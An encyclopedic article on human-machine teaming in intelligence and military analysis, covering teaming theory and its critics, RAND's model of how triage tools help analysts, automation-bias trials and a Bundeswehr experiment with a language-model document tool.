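# Human-machine teaming in intelligence and military analysis

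## What human-machine teaming is, and the case against stand-alone AI

Human-machine teaming is the practice of arranging work so that people and AI systems depend on and inform each other, and each can redirect the other. Researchers also call it human-AI teaming or human-autonomy teaming, and they study it in aircraft, hospitals and video games as well as in intelligence and military staff work. There, the AI system is usually a decision-support tool, meaning software that sorts, summarises, predicts or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. The hope is that the person and the tool together will do better than either would alone, though they may outperform only one of the two.

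The term "human-machine teaming" covers very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) examined 53 experimental papers and sorted the teams into five types, using features such as who depended on whom, who led and how members communicated. In one paper, a person and an AI system checked faces at the door of a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI system flew a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one type to another. They also found that the usual definitions give no practical way to tell an AI teammate from a tool.

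### What an analyst does, and where the tools come in

*AI and expertise*, an article written for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes decision-makers as delegating the work of observing and interpreting the world to an intelligence service. They do so because a policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations and a military planner cannot inspect the enemy's missiles in person.

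The standard model of intelligence work is the intelligence cycle: direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Suppose a minister wants to know whether a neighbouring state is about to move troops to the border. That question is the direction. Collection gathers material from satellites, intercepted messages, informants and newspapers. Processing makes the material readable through translation, transcription and the labelling of images. The analyst then compares explanations, weighs the sources and states a judgment with a degree of confidence. Dissemination takes the judgment to the minister, whose next question starts the cycle again. Agencies word the steps differently. The CIA's briefing *The intelligence cycle* gives analysis and production a step of their own, while *What is Intelligence?*, a public page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI),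 which leads the US agencies, has "exploitation" in that place. There is also feedback between the steps, since an analyst halfway through a draft may find a gap and ask for more collection.

AI tools can be used at any step of analysis, and their effect depends on the step. A tool that translates or ranks incoming reports changes what the analyst reads, while one that drafts the judgment changes the analyst's starting point for deciding what to think. *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describes an imagined system that would help throughout the process. Analysts traditionally keep their own lists of important questions; the software would compare the lists of many analysts and suggest questions to each. It would learn from an analyst's searches, offer reports unprompted and alert two colleagues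 whose searches overlapped. Analyst and software would form hypotheses together, and the software would search for evidence for and against the leading ones. Once the analyst had picked a working hypothesis, the software would draft the report. It would also flag information that fitted no existing model, leaving the analyst to decide whether the information was irrelevant or the models were wrong.

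In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced plans to carry out much of that 2019 research agenda, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards and flag trends for review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He also said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, which Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described as written with no human involvement. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes changing the intelligence cycle itself so that collection, analysis and dissemination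 run concurrently, with people and AI systems exchanging information in real time.

Military staffs do the same kind of work, but closer to action. A tool may help them produce a course of action, which is one of the candidate plans a commander chooses from. It may also help with target nomination, which means proposing a person, place or object for attack, before review and approval.

### Terms for judging the combination

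A tool that scans satellite images for missile launchers can produce false alarms, such as marking a grain lorry as a launcher, and misses, such as failing to mark a launcher under netting.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. An analyst with this bias might report the lorry as a launcher because the screen shows a red box around it, or never look at the netting because no box marks it.

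Calibrated reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Trusting it everywhere and distrusting it everywhere are equally poor calibration. An analyst might accept the tool's boxes over open desert, where it rarely errs, and examine every image of farmland by eye.

Augmentation means that a person and a tool together do better than the person alone. Synergy means that together they do better than either alone. Suppose the analyst working alone judges 70 images in 100 correctly and the tool working alone judges 85. If the pair reaches 80, there is augmentation without synergy. The tool has improved the analyst's result by ten points, but the organisation would have done five points better by letting the tool run unattended. If the pair reaches 90, there is synergy. Synergy always includes augmentation, but many pairs show augmentation without synergy,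 so anyone who claims that a pair does "better together" needs to specify whether that means better than the person alone or better than either alone.

### The argument of *No AI Is an Island*

In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) argued that AI developers were building for the wrong kind of success. Most AI systems, they wrote, lack "teaming intelligence", the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence, and this limits what even a very capable system achieves in use. Matthew Johnson is a researcher at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and a retired naval aviator. Alonso Vera heads the division at NASA's Ames Research Center that studies how people and systems work together.

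Johnson and Vera's first example is a piece of music played as a duet. The notes may be the same as in a solo, but each player has to follow the other, signal, and adjust. If either fails to do so, the duet fails, however well the other plays. They think most human work resembles a duet. An analyst's work does, because a translation without a note on its doubtful words can spoil the assessment based on it.

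They use "interdependence" to mean the set of relationships through which parties manage their dependence on each other, not just the fact that each lacks something. These relationships have to match, since one party can give only what the other can take. Some are required, as when the analyst cannot begin until the translation exists. Others are opportunistic, such as giving a warning, reporting progress or mentioning something unexpected. These improve the work but aren't necessary for it to continue.

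Four facets organise the rest of the theory.

- State is what each party knows of the situation, the task and the other party. Teams need common ground here, meaning shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. If the analyst knows that an informant has lost credibility and the ranking software still weights that informant highly, the common ground has gone.
- Structure is the pattern of who depends on whom, which comes partly from the task and partly from the organisation. One unit's output may be the next unit's input, or two parties may pass work back and forth.
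- Skills are the mechanisms for coordinating, such as showing one's status or asking for help.
- Strategy is the reasoning about when to use those mechanisms, for instance whether a new report justifies interrupting someone now or can wait for the morning.

All four start at design time, because engineers' choices at that stage limit what the team can do later. Engineers usually build the automation first and let its abilities determine how people interact with it. Johnson and Vera want to reverse this order, so that the interdependencies determine what the automation must be able to do.

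The skills they single out are observability, predictability and directability, which mean that each party can see, anticipate and influence what the other is doing. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, turns the same properties into software requirements. Its wording makes it easier to picture what an analyst would see on a screen, for example when using a tool that drafts a morning summary about a foreign port from several hundred overnight reports.

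McDermott and colleagues define observability to include insight into the information sources and calculations behind a recommendation. On the screen, each sentence of the draft would link to the reports behind it, and a line at the top would give the number of reports processed and list the files that failed to open. Johnson and Vera add that observability applies to both the person and the machine. The tool should also have a record of what the analyst has already read, so that it does not present old news as new.

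Predictability means the analyst can anticipate how the tool will behave. The analyst would see a notice that the ranking will change at six o'clock, when new imagery arrives, and a standing warning that the tool does badly on scanned handwriting. Without the notice, a report at the top of the list at half past five may have disappeared when the analyst looks again.

Directability would give the analyst controls to exclude a discredited source, keep a report at the top of the list, ask for a second explanation of the same facts or stop the run. The next draft would keep the analyst's corrections. McDermott and colleagues tie this to responsibility, because people answer for how the system performs and so need the means to override it.

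Johnson and Vera expect people to reach calibrated reliance through the three properties together. Seeing what a partner is doing and anticipating what it will do give people clues about where it is competent, and being able to intervene limits the damage when those clues are wrong. Much technology has what they call "invisible incompetence", and its users drift towards blind trust or contempt.

### Why more capability should need more teaming

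Johnson and Vera claim that a more capable machine usually needs more from the people around it, and point out that pilots typically need longer training for more advanced airliners than for their predecessors. In intelligence analysis, for example, a keyword search leaves nearly every judgment to the analyst, while software that writes a summary also chooses which reports to leave out and which of two conflicting accounts to put first. The analyst can correct those choices only if the software shows them, so software that does more of the work also has to show more of it.

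Johnson and Vera's household example fits their argument less well. The first Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, moved around at random. A later model maps the room and has an app that shows its owner which parts it has cleaned and lets them schedule the next run. Johnson and Vera take this as proof that mature technology always ends up needing teaming. It could just as easily mean that a better algorithm made some convenient features possible, since the Roomba would still clean the floor if nobody opened the app.

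They accept that technology should compensate for human limits, but object to the inference that it should therefore replace people. A designer who thinks in terms of replacement tends to compare people and machines badly. The designer may set real human failures against an imagined flawless machine, or assume that a machine that performs impressively once has the general competence of a person who performed that well. Replacing people also seldom works as planned, because someone still has to set the goals, watch for anomalies and take over when the automation fails. Airliners fly most of a route by themselves, yet pilots in a 2013 study that Johnson and Vera cite reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. Accident statistics include pilots' errors but not these rescues. A designer set on replacing people will also not look for ways to strengthen them.

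Philip Cohen, Barbara Grosz, Candace Sidner and Liz Sonenberg, who had helped to found the computational study of teamwork, replied to the article in a letter, *The Case for Teamwork* (2019). They wrote that the case was neither new nor as neglected as the article suggested, and that they and many others had been making it for three decades. Their attached reading list runs from theories of joint plans in the late 1980s to working software for collaboration. Johnson and Vera answered that they had never claimed the case was new. They said their complaint was about systems in actual use and was addressed to the engineers and AI researchers "who still do not get it".

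The answer is fair, and McDermott and colleagues had said much the same a year earlier, that there was plenty of published guidance on teaming and developers of operational systems rarely used it. But if thirty years of good theory had so little effect on products, either the developers were ignoring something they needed or they were managing well enough without it. Only the record of deployed systems can show which is true, so the article's argument depends on its examples.

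### The evidence from ships, rovers and cars

The US Navy designed the littoral combat ship to run largely by itself, so that a small crew could concentrate on the mission. According to Johnson and Vera, it had a crew of about 55, a third the size of a frigate's. The crew needed 18 months of training, compared with six for other crews, and their average age was 30, compared with 21 across the navy. The ship could meet only about a third of a frigate's mission goals, so output had fallen in proportion to crew size, while each sailor cost more to train. This is good evidence that automation can shift work without reducing it, but weaker evidence that neglect of teaming was the cause, because Johnson and Vera admit they had no data on how much effort the designers had put into teaming.

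A planning tool for NASA's Mars rovers is the better example. In 2002 Ames fielded software that took in a day's activities and constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each, and produced an optimal schedule at the press of a button marked "Plan All". The mission's engineers, who called it "the blender", nearly abandoned it before the rovers landed. It rearranged everything, so nobody could check or adjust the result, and it could not represent every constraint as the scientists understood it. The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place, and got one. Specialists in human-computer interaction then watched them work and concluded that pinning was a workaround, and that the engineers wanted the software to change their arrangement as little as possible. A new algorithm did this while still optimising the plan, and planning became much faster than the mission had expected. NASA went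 on using the system for later Mars missions and on the space station.

This comparison is close to a fair test because the task stayed the same while the teaming changed. The fix was in the algorithm, not the display. Still, Johnson and Vera give no measured times, and Vera has led development of NASA mission software, including software for those rovers.

Johnson and Vera's boldest comparison, between Waymo and Tesla, has held up worst. Google had decided early on that its self-driving project, now Waymo, would eliminate the driver. Tesla had started with an ordinary car and added assistance that let drivers set the following distance, gave them some influence over lane changes and warned them when their hands left the wheel. Johnson and Vera thought the most telling fact was that Tesla's cars had been on sale for years, while Waymo's were still not a commercial product in 2019.

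Waymo designed its cars to operate without a driver, and it offered driverless rides before Tesla, which continued to sell assistance that a driver must supervise. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020 and later extended it to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Its own analyses report fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same places. When Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car.

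The comparison was a poor test even in 2019. A car that a licensed driver supervises can go on sale long before one that has to drive unsupervised, so the dates reflected how much each company was attempting. They did not show that a driver with Tesla's assistance drove better than a driver without it. Waymo employs remote staff who advise a car when its software cannot resolve a scene, and passengers, police and fire crews all have to deal with the vehicles. Removing the driver shifted the interdependence to other people, which supports Johnson and Vera's narrower point that people remain somewhere in the system. But Waymo's example counts against any suggestion that a product must fail if it has no role for the person who used to do the job.

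### Two rival views

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the word "teammate". In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he urges readers to reject the idea that autonomous machines can replace human intelligence, creativity and responsibility, and he finds the stock picture of a human hand shaking a robot's hand archaic. His framework, which the university's human-computer interaction laboratory (HCIL) describes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, combines high automation with high human control, and its models are the "supertool" and the remotely operated device. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, quotes his objection that the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate human abilities instead of exploiting what computers do differently. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he also objects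 that shared agency leaves it unclear who answers for a mistake, which is a serious objection for a staff that nominates targets.

Defenders of teaming reply that Shneiderman is attacking a claim they do not make. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) holds that team members need not be equal in capability, responsibility or authority, and that the AI system should never take control from the person. Critics in the 2024 review add that Shneiderman's side argues from easy examples, while people proposed the teammate idea for demanding work with several things going on at once.

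Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary. A supertool that an analyst can understand, anticipate and control would have most of the features that Johnson and Vera ask for. The two sides differ more over software that acts on its own initiative. McDermott and colleagues consider it good teamwork for a system to reorganise priorities by itself as a person's goals change. Someone who wants a tool would prefer the system to wait for instructions, and would be uneasy about Ellis's forecast, also in Defense One, that the CIA will come to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

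The other rival view is that people should hand over any task the machine does better. This view predates modern AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons of clinicians with simple formulas and found the formula at least as accurate in nearly all of them. Supporters of this view argue that if the formula is more accurate, a person who can override it will spoil more correct answers than he fixes, so it is better to let the formula run and give the person other work. Meehl allowed for rare, decisive facts that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg that keeps a man from his weekly trip to the cinema.

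In the numerical example above, the pair scored 80 and the tool alone scored 85, which is the kind of result these people have in mind. Johnson and Vera would answer that the pairing was badly designed. They may be right, but the same answer could be given after any disappointing result, and it becomes convincing only when a redesigned pairing beats the tool. The replacement view is also hard to apply in intelligence work, because it depends on scoring the machine's work. A linguist can grade a machine translation the same day, but a forecast of whether a government will invade its neighbour may be tested only once in ten years, against an opponent who has every reason to mislead the machine.

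The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), which a committee under the engineer Mica Endsley wrote for the US Air Force's research laboratory, gives reasons against both removing people and keeping them only as monitors. The committee judged that AI would remain inadequate on its own in many complex and novel situations for the foreseeable future. It also found that thirty years of research had shown people to be poor monitors of complex automation. They misunderstand what the system is doing, lose track of the situation, take on the system's biases and let their own skills decay, so having a person only watch the system offers little protection. The committee saw real value in treating person and machine as a team, in which the person should generally have authority, for ethical and practical reasons. It judged that such teams would outperform people or AI systems working alone only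 if people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time.

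## Sorting incoming reports: when an accurate tool helps the analyst

Intelligence services collect far more than their analysts can read. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then head of the US agency that handles satellite imagery, said it would need eight million analysts to examine by hand all the commercial imagery it expected over the next twenty years. Software that picks out what deserves a look is an obvious remedy, and engineers have many standard scores for how well it does so. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study by the US research organisation RAND for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, examined how well those scores measure the software's usefulness to analysts.

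Performance is how well a system does its narrow task, while effectiveness is whether it achieves the purpose behind the task. For a self-driving car, recognising stop signs is performance and stopping at them is effectiveness.

### Four roles, and what an error costs in each

Agencies would ideally measure a tool's effect on national security, but nobody can do this reliably because it would mean knowing how events would have gone if a minister had read a different report. Ish and colleagues instead consider only who uses the output next and how a mistake would affect them. They identify four roles.

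- Automated analysis changes the material without human supervision, for example by transcribing, translating and summarising intercepted calls. Its value depends on whether the reader comes away with a true picture. If the tool writes whole reports, the agency can grade them by the standards it applies to its analysts.
- Evaluation support grades the agency's own output, for example by scoring reports for objectivity or tracking which priorities they cover. Errors here distort decisions about which programmes to expand and whom to promote.
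- Collection support helps decide where to point a camera or fly a drone. A bad choice wastes sensor time and may put the drone at risk.
- Information prioritisation directs analysts to the items most worth reading. A bad choice wastes their time, and the tool's value is the share of useful items they find in the time they have.

Ish and colleagues found no general way to put a value on errors in automated analysis and evaluation support without first deciding what intelligence itself is worth. Errors in collection support and prioritisation are easier to value, since both use a limited resource and the return can be counted. One product may fill several roles. For example, a system that warns of a cyberattack and predicts its timing both directs attention and does analysis, so an evaluator would have to score the two functions separately.

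### The model of prioritisation

Ish and colleagues built a mathematical model for prioritisation only. Let $N$ be the number of reports that arrive in a day, $r$ the share that matter, and $M$ the number the analysts can read. The tool labels each report useful or not useful. Its catch rate $c$ is the share of important reports it flags, which engineers call recall. Its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of unimportant reports it flags. The number of flagged reports is then

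$$F = N\,[\,c\,r + f\,(1-r)\,].$$

The analysts read flagged reports first, in random order. If they cannot get through them all, the number of important reports they can expect to find is

$$\text{found} = M \times \frac{c\,r\,N}{F}.$$

The fraction is the tool's precision, meaning the share of its flags that are correct. If the analysts finish the flagged reports and have time left, they pick at random from the rest:

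$$\text{found} = c\,r\,N + (M-F) \times \frac{(1-c)\,r\,N}{N-F}.$$

Plotted against reading time, this gives a line that climbs steadily while the flagged reports last and then almost flattens.

The formulas depend on several simplifying assumptions, most of which Ish and colleagues acknowledge: more material arrives than anyone can read, each report is either useful or useless, all reports take equally long to read, and analysts can't tell from a headline or sender whether a report is useful. The formulas also depend on analysts recognising an important report when they open it.

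### Why the more accurate tool can be the worse one

Ish and colleagues give the example of an imagery analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, of which ten are useful, and has time to view 100. Without help, she finds one useful image every ten days. One hypothetical system catches 62% of the useful images and wrongly flags 2% of the others, so it labels 98% of all images correctly. A second catches only 10% of the useful images but wrongly flags only 1% of the others, which makes it 99% accurate. She finds three useful images a day with the first system but only one with the second, even though the second is more accurate.

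Accuracy is misleading here because 9,990 of the 10,000 images are useless, so the score depends almost entirely on how the system handles those. A system that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

When a tool flags more reports than analysts can read, reducing false alarms can help more than raising the catch rate. In an invented example, separate from Ish and colleagues' figures, 10,000 reports arrive, 100 of them matter, and the analysts can read 300. Tool A catches 90% of the important reports and has a 5% false-alarm rate, so it flags 90 important reports and 495 unimportant ones. If the analysts read 300 of these 585 at random, they find about 46 that matter. Tool B has the same false-alarm rate but catches 99% of the important reports. This cuts the misses from ten to one, but the analysts find only about 50. Tool C keeps the 90% catch rate and cuts the false-alarm rate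 to 2%. It flags only 288 reports, so the analysts can read them all and find 90 that matter.

| | Reports flagged | Found by reading 300 | Found by reading 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 3 | 6 |
| Tool A (90% caught, 5% false alarms) | 585 | 46 | 90 |
| Tool B (99% caught, 5% false alarms) | 594 | 50 | 99 |
| Tool C (90% caught, 2% false alarms) | 288 | 90 | 90 |

When a tool flags more reports than analysts can read, its usefulness depends on its catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate. That ratio is 18 for Tool A, about 20 for Tool B and 45 for Tool C. Once analysts can read everything flagged, the catch rate matters most. Tool B overtakes Tool C when analysts can read about 540 reports a day, so the right purchase depends on staffing, which software tests don't measure.

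Most such tools score each item and flag those above an adjustable threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but also misses more important items. Ish and colleagues show that, under a mild mathematical condition, the best threshold flags exactly as many items as the analysts can read. Suppose a stricter setting of Tool A flagged 300 reports and caught only 75 of the important ones. Its catch rate would be lower, but the analysts would find 75 important reports instead of 46. If the software displays its scores and analysts read from the highest score down, they get the same result without anyone setting a threshold.

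Ish and colleagues trained a language classifier on pairs of questions from the website Quora to show how much the choice of threshold can matter. An analyst who read 40% of the items would find between 40% and nearly 100% of the useful ones, depending on the threshold. With the best settings, an analyst would find about 90% of the useful items by reading 20% of the total, but would have to read 40% to be nearly certain of finding any given one. These figures don't show how well a tool would sort intelligence reports, but a manager could plot the share of useful items found against the share read for a real tool, and use the curve to decide how many analysts to assign to it. The threshold would have to be reset whenever the number of analysts changed.

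Published research has often left out how much time analysts have. *After the Breach* (2024), a review of eleven systems that help companies respond to cyberattacks, found that only one took this into account.

### Measures that put a price on errors

One way to build the mission into a score is to state what each kind of error costs. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called MATERIAL to let analysts search foreign-language documents with English queries. Its main measure, as NIST's *The Official Original Derivation of AQWV* sets it out, is

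$$\text{value} = 1 - (P_{\text{miss}} + \beta\,P_{\text{FA}}), \qquad \beta = \frac{C}{V}\left(\frac{1}{P_{\text{relevant}}}-1\right).$$

Here $P_{\text{miss}}$ and $P_{\text{FA}}$ are the rates of misses and false alarms, $C$ is the cost of a false alarm, $V$ is the value of a correct find, and $P_{\text{relevant}}$ is the estimated proportion of documents that are relevant. The penalty on false alarms increases as relevant documents become rarer, because even a low false-alarm rate across a huge number of irrelevant documents gives the reader too many to review.

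When one report in a hundred matters, Tool B scores higher than Tool C on this measure only if finding an important report is worth more than 33 false alarms. An agency that fears missing a warning might well set that figure at several hundred and choose Tool B. But analysts with time to read only 300 reports would then find 50 important ones, instead of the 90 they would find with Tool C. The weight given to a false alarm therefore has to reflect how scarce reading time is, as well as how serious a miss would be.

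Ish and colleagues doubt that false alarms and misses can be given comparable values in intelligence work. With a missile warning system, for example, a false alarm disrupts a base's routine and a miss may lead to deaths, and these harms have no common unit. Their model instead fixes the reading time and counts what the analysts miss. Someone still has to decide how many misses are acceptable, but a commander can understand that question.

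It is also not enough for a tool to be as accurate as the people whose work it takes over. Ish and colleagues point out that a person and a machine with equal error rates may make mistakes on different items, perhaps dark images for one and crowded images for the other. A tool can also process far more than people did. If an office used to check a sample of reports for objectivity and software now checks all of them at the same error rate, more authors will receive undeserved bad marks.

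### What happens when people work from the flags

Analysts experience a tool's accuracy as the share of its flags that are correct, which can be far lower than a laboratory test suggests. If developers tested Tool A on a collection in which half the reports mattered, about 95% of its flags would be correct. In use, where one report in a hundred matters, only about 15% are. Even with Tool C, more than two in three flags are wrong. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) warns that threat detectors that do well in testing can "cry wolf" in operation, and that operators may switch them off. It suggests passing one system's alarms through further systems in tiers.

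*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers often deliberately accept false alarms, setting thresholds low to miss as little as possible, and that these alarms can make people slower and less inclined to respond. The effect isn't universal. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that drivers ignored warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable, and cites simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate. But if the effect does occur among analysts, the formula overstates how many important reports they find. For example, if they come to dismiss, after a glance, a third of the important reports that Tool A flags, they find about 31 instead of 46.

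Analysts who read only the reports a tool flags never see the ones it misses. They may complain to the developers about false alarms, which annoy them and waste a few minutes each, but they can't complain about missed reports they don't know exist. User feedback will therefore push the tool towards flagging fewer reports, whether or not that makes it more useful. If developers retrain the tool on analysts' ratings of what they read, the new data will contain no examples of the reports it missed.

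Having people review the unflagged material helps less than one might expect. The best measurement comes from computer security, where analysts sort suspicious emails reported by staff. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product with 167 professional security analysts. One group worked without the tool, another saw its verdicts and reasons, and a third received emails in the tool's order without knowing why. Each analyst judged 25 emails. The tool had made no errors on the original collection, so Bono planted some, such as by attaching a "not malicious" verdict and a plausible reason to a malicious email.

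Analysts who saw the verdicts overlooked 46% of the planted misses, compared with 17% in the group without the tool. Experiments on aircraft identification have also measured this kind of automation bias. It appeared even though the analysts knew that about one "not malicious" verdict in twenty was wrong. Each of their queues contained only one planted miss, so the 46% comes from about 56 decisions, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. The two groups hardly differed on planted false alarms, which misled 54% of those who saw the verdicts and 48% of those who did not.

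Bono concludes that analysts should not see the emails the tool has cleared, since they mostly agree with it anyway. Removing those emails produced most of the gain in productivity. Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the tool made no errors, and five times as many with the planted errors. This is a strong argument when time is short. But when the tool wrongly labelled malicious emails "not malicious", analysts who saw that verdict still caught 54% of them, and under Bono's arrangement they would catch none. That loss may be tolerable for emails that other defences can stop, but much less so for the only report of an attack.

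A more accurate tool may make analysts more likely to miss the errors it does make. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research in which people were more likely to stop checking a system when it was highly reliable, so they tended to miss the few remaining errors.

### What an evaluation would have to measure

To include analysts in the model, an evaluator would need their error rates as well as the tool's. In Bono's trial, analysts working alone recognised only 82% of the ordinary malicious emails they opened. At that rate, they would recognise about 74 of the 90 important reports that Tool C puts in front of them. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) includes such errors in a model of security alerts, with analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks. As they review more alerts, false alarms that lead to action fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also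 falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts wrongly dismiss some real attacks. Unreviewed alerts still lead to action in that model, whereas in RAND's model an unread report is lost, so reading more reports can only help.

Missed reports are the hardest errors to count. Tool C leaves ten important reports among 9,712 unflagged ones, so someone who read a thousand of those at random would expect to find about one. Planting reports whose importance is already known, as Bono did with emails, takes much less work, but it tests only for the kinds of miss that the evaluators can imagine. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, advise the US Air Force to consider building datasets that would train analysts to recognise useful material themselves, so that their skills do not fade. These datasets could also serve as test material.

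The analysts' workload and the tool's misses also have to be reported together. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests language models on 1,247 security alerts, reports the share of alerts passed to analysts and warns against interpreting it without the miss rate. Its own system, AIDA, missed seven attacks, and in four of them at least one of its record searches had returned nothing. A tool could flag empty searches next to its verdict to give the analyst a reason to check those alerts before others.

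Trust changes with experience, so the test has to run long enough for analysts to grow tired of false alarms or stop checking. A session of 25 emails is too short. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) describe a useful design in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of underwater mine detection. Participants searched sonar images without software, then with software set to a lower and a higher false-alarm rate, and only some were told that the rate had changed. An intelligence agency could do the same with old reports whose importance is now known, and count how many important ones its analysts found under each setting in a fixed number of hours. It would also need a trial in which someone writes reports designed to evade the tool, because Ish and colleagues assume that no adversary is trying to do so.

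## The Bundeswehr experiment on document analysis

After analysts have chosen which reports to read, they have to find answers in them, often quickly. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, helps with this. The tool was deepCOM, a demonstrator from the German firm Aleph Alpha. The participants were 30 soldiers of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, studying for a master's degree in intelligence and security. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool's AI functions and excluded one person for technical reasons, which left 14 with the functions and 15 without.

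### The tool and the task

Both groups used the same screen, and deepCOM added three functions for one of them.

The first was a search that accepts a whole question. When asked how the United States attacked the Al Shayrat airfield, it returned "with Tomahawk cruise missiles" and showed the passage behind the answer. A different spelling of the airfield's name produced almost the same answer. The control group had a keyword search, which ranks texts by how often they contain the chosen words. Military analysts usually have only this kind of search, because their databases have to stay in a secure environment. Keyword tools also work poorly with several terms at once. In a catalogue of research data, *Comparing how Large Language Models perform against keyword-based searches* (2026) found that "retail and footfall" returned five results in the keyword tool, while a full question on the subject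 returned 124 in a language-model tool.

The second function cut each paragraph to one sentence, which reduced an article to between a third and a half of its length. The control group saw the paragraph's opening words instead. The function mostly shortened sentences by deleting parts of them, because versions that let the model use its own words had mixed in outside knowledge from its training. But deletion can also remove relevant details. In an example from Nitzl and colleagues, the original sentence describes how an air strike on a small rebel-held town released an unidentified gas at about seven on Tuesday morning. The summary keeps the air strike, the town's name and the gas, but drops the time and the rebels, both of which the exercise asked about.

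The third function tagged times and the names of people, places and organisations, highlighted them in colour and put the places on a map. The control group had no substitute for it.

Everyone worked from the same 50 news articles about Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria where sarin gas killed at least 86 people on 4 April 2017. The American, British, French and German governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said the air force had bombed a rebel gas store or factory with conventional weapons. The United States responded to the attack by firing cruise missiles at the Al Shayrat air base. All 50 articles contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest had nothing to do with it. One article was about food bikes, and another came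 from a satirical website.

The participants had to brief a military leader in writing. They had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions in their own words, citing at least one article for each answer. A timer then moved them on to 19 propositions, such as "The chemical gas released is exclusively sarin". In the remaining five minutes they rated how likely each one was, on NATO's five-step scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and how confident they were in that judgment, given the quality of the information.

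Seven experienced military analysts, who had been soldiers for 21.5 years on average, did the same exercise without the AI functions or a time limit. They took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes. Nitzl and colleagues marked the participants against the analysts' answers.

### The scores

The group with deepCOM scored 18.2 points on average, 59% more than the control group's 11.5. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few participants, and the published figures are compatible with a true difference of anything from about 2 points to more than 11. In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the tool made no difference.

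| Questions about | With deepCOM | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place, time and who controlled the area | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| Evidence for and against a gas release, and the substances | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.365 |
| Casualties, their legal status and material damage | 3.6 | 2.1 | under 0.001 |
| Whom Germany, the US and Russia blamed | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.061 |
| The two accounts of how the gas escaped | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.219 |
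| The US air strike | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.053 |
| German, Syrian and Russian reactions to the strike | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.378 |
| All questions | 18.2 | 11.5 | 0.007 |

Nitzl and colleagues count significant gains in four of the seven blocks of questions. The gains on place and time and on casualties are significant at the usual 5% level, but those on blame and on the US strike only at the looser 10% level.

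They explain that the tool helps when the answer is short and factual. The answer to "How many people were injured?" is in one sentence of one article, so the search can find it directly. To explain how Russia and Syria accounted for the gas, a participant has to collect claims from several articles, notice where they conflict and write an argument. The search returns an answer and a passage, and the summaries shorten one paragraph at a time, but neither combines the claims into an argument.

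This explanation is plausible, but the scores support it less firmly than the p-values suggest. The deepCOM group did 71% better than the control group on the two accounts of the release and 73% better on the reactions to the strike. Both gains are proportionally larger than the 45% on place and time, but they were not statistically significant because individual scores varied so much. The argumentative questions also mostly came late, when many participants were running out of time, so the effect of their difficulty can't be separated from the effect of their position. The best support for the explanation is the block of questions on the evidence for and against a gas release, which came early and on which the deepCOM group did only 14% better. A larger trial would have to shuffle the order of the questions to settle the matter.

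The deepCOM group's probability ratings for the propositions were on average 0.85 standard deviations from the experts' mean, compared with 1.04 for the control group. Nitzl and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047, but their test uses an approximation that gives slightly too low a p-value with small samples. An ordinary t-test on the same figures gives about 0.06, so the result is borderline. The difference came from two blocks of propositions, one about which gas it was and the other about what the United States intended by its strike. The control group was slightly closer to the experts on the damage to the airfield.

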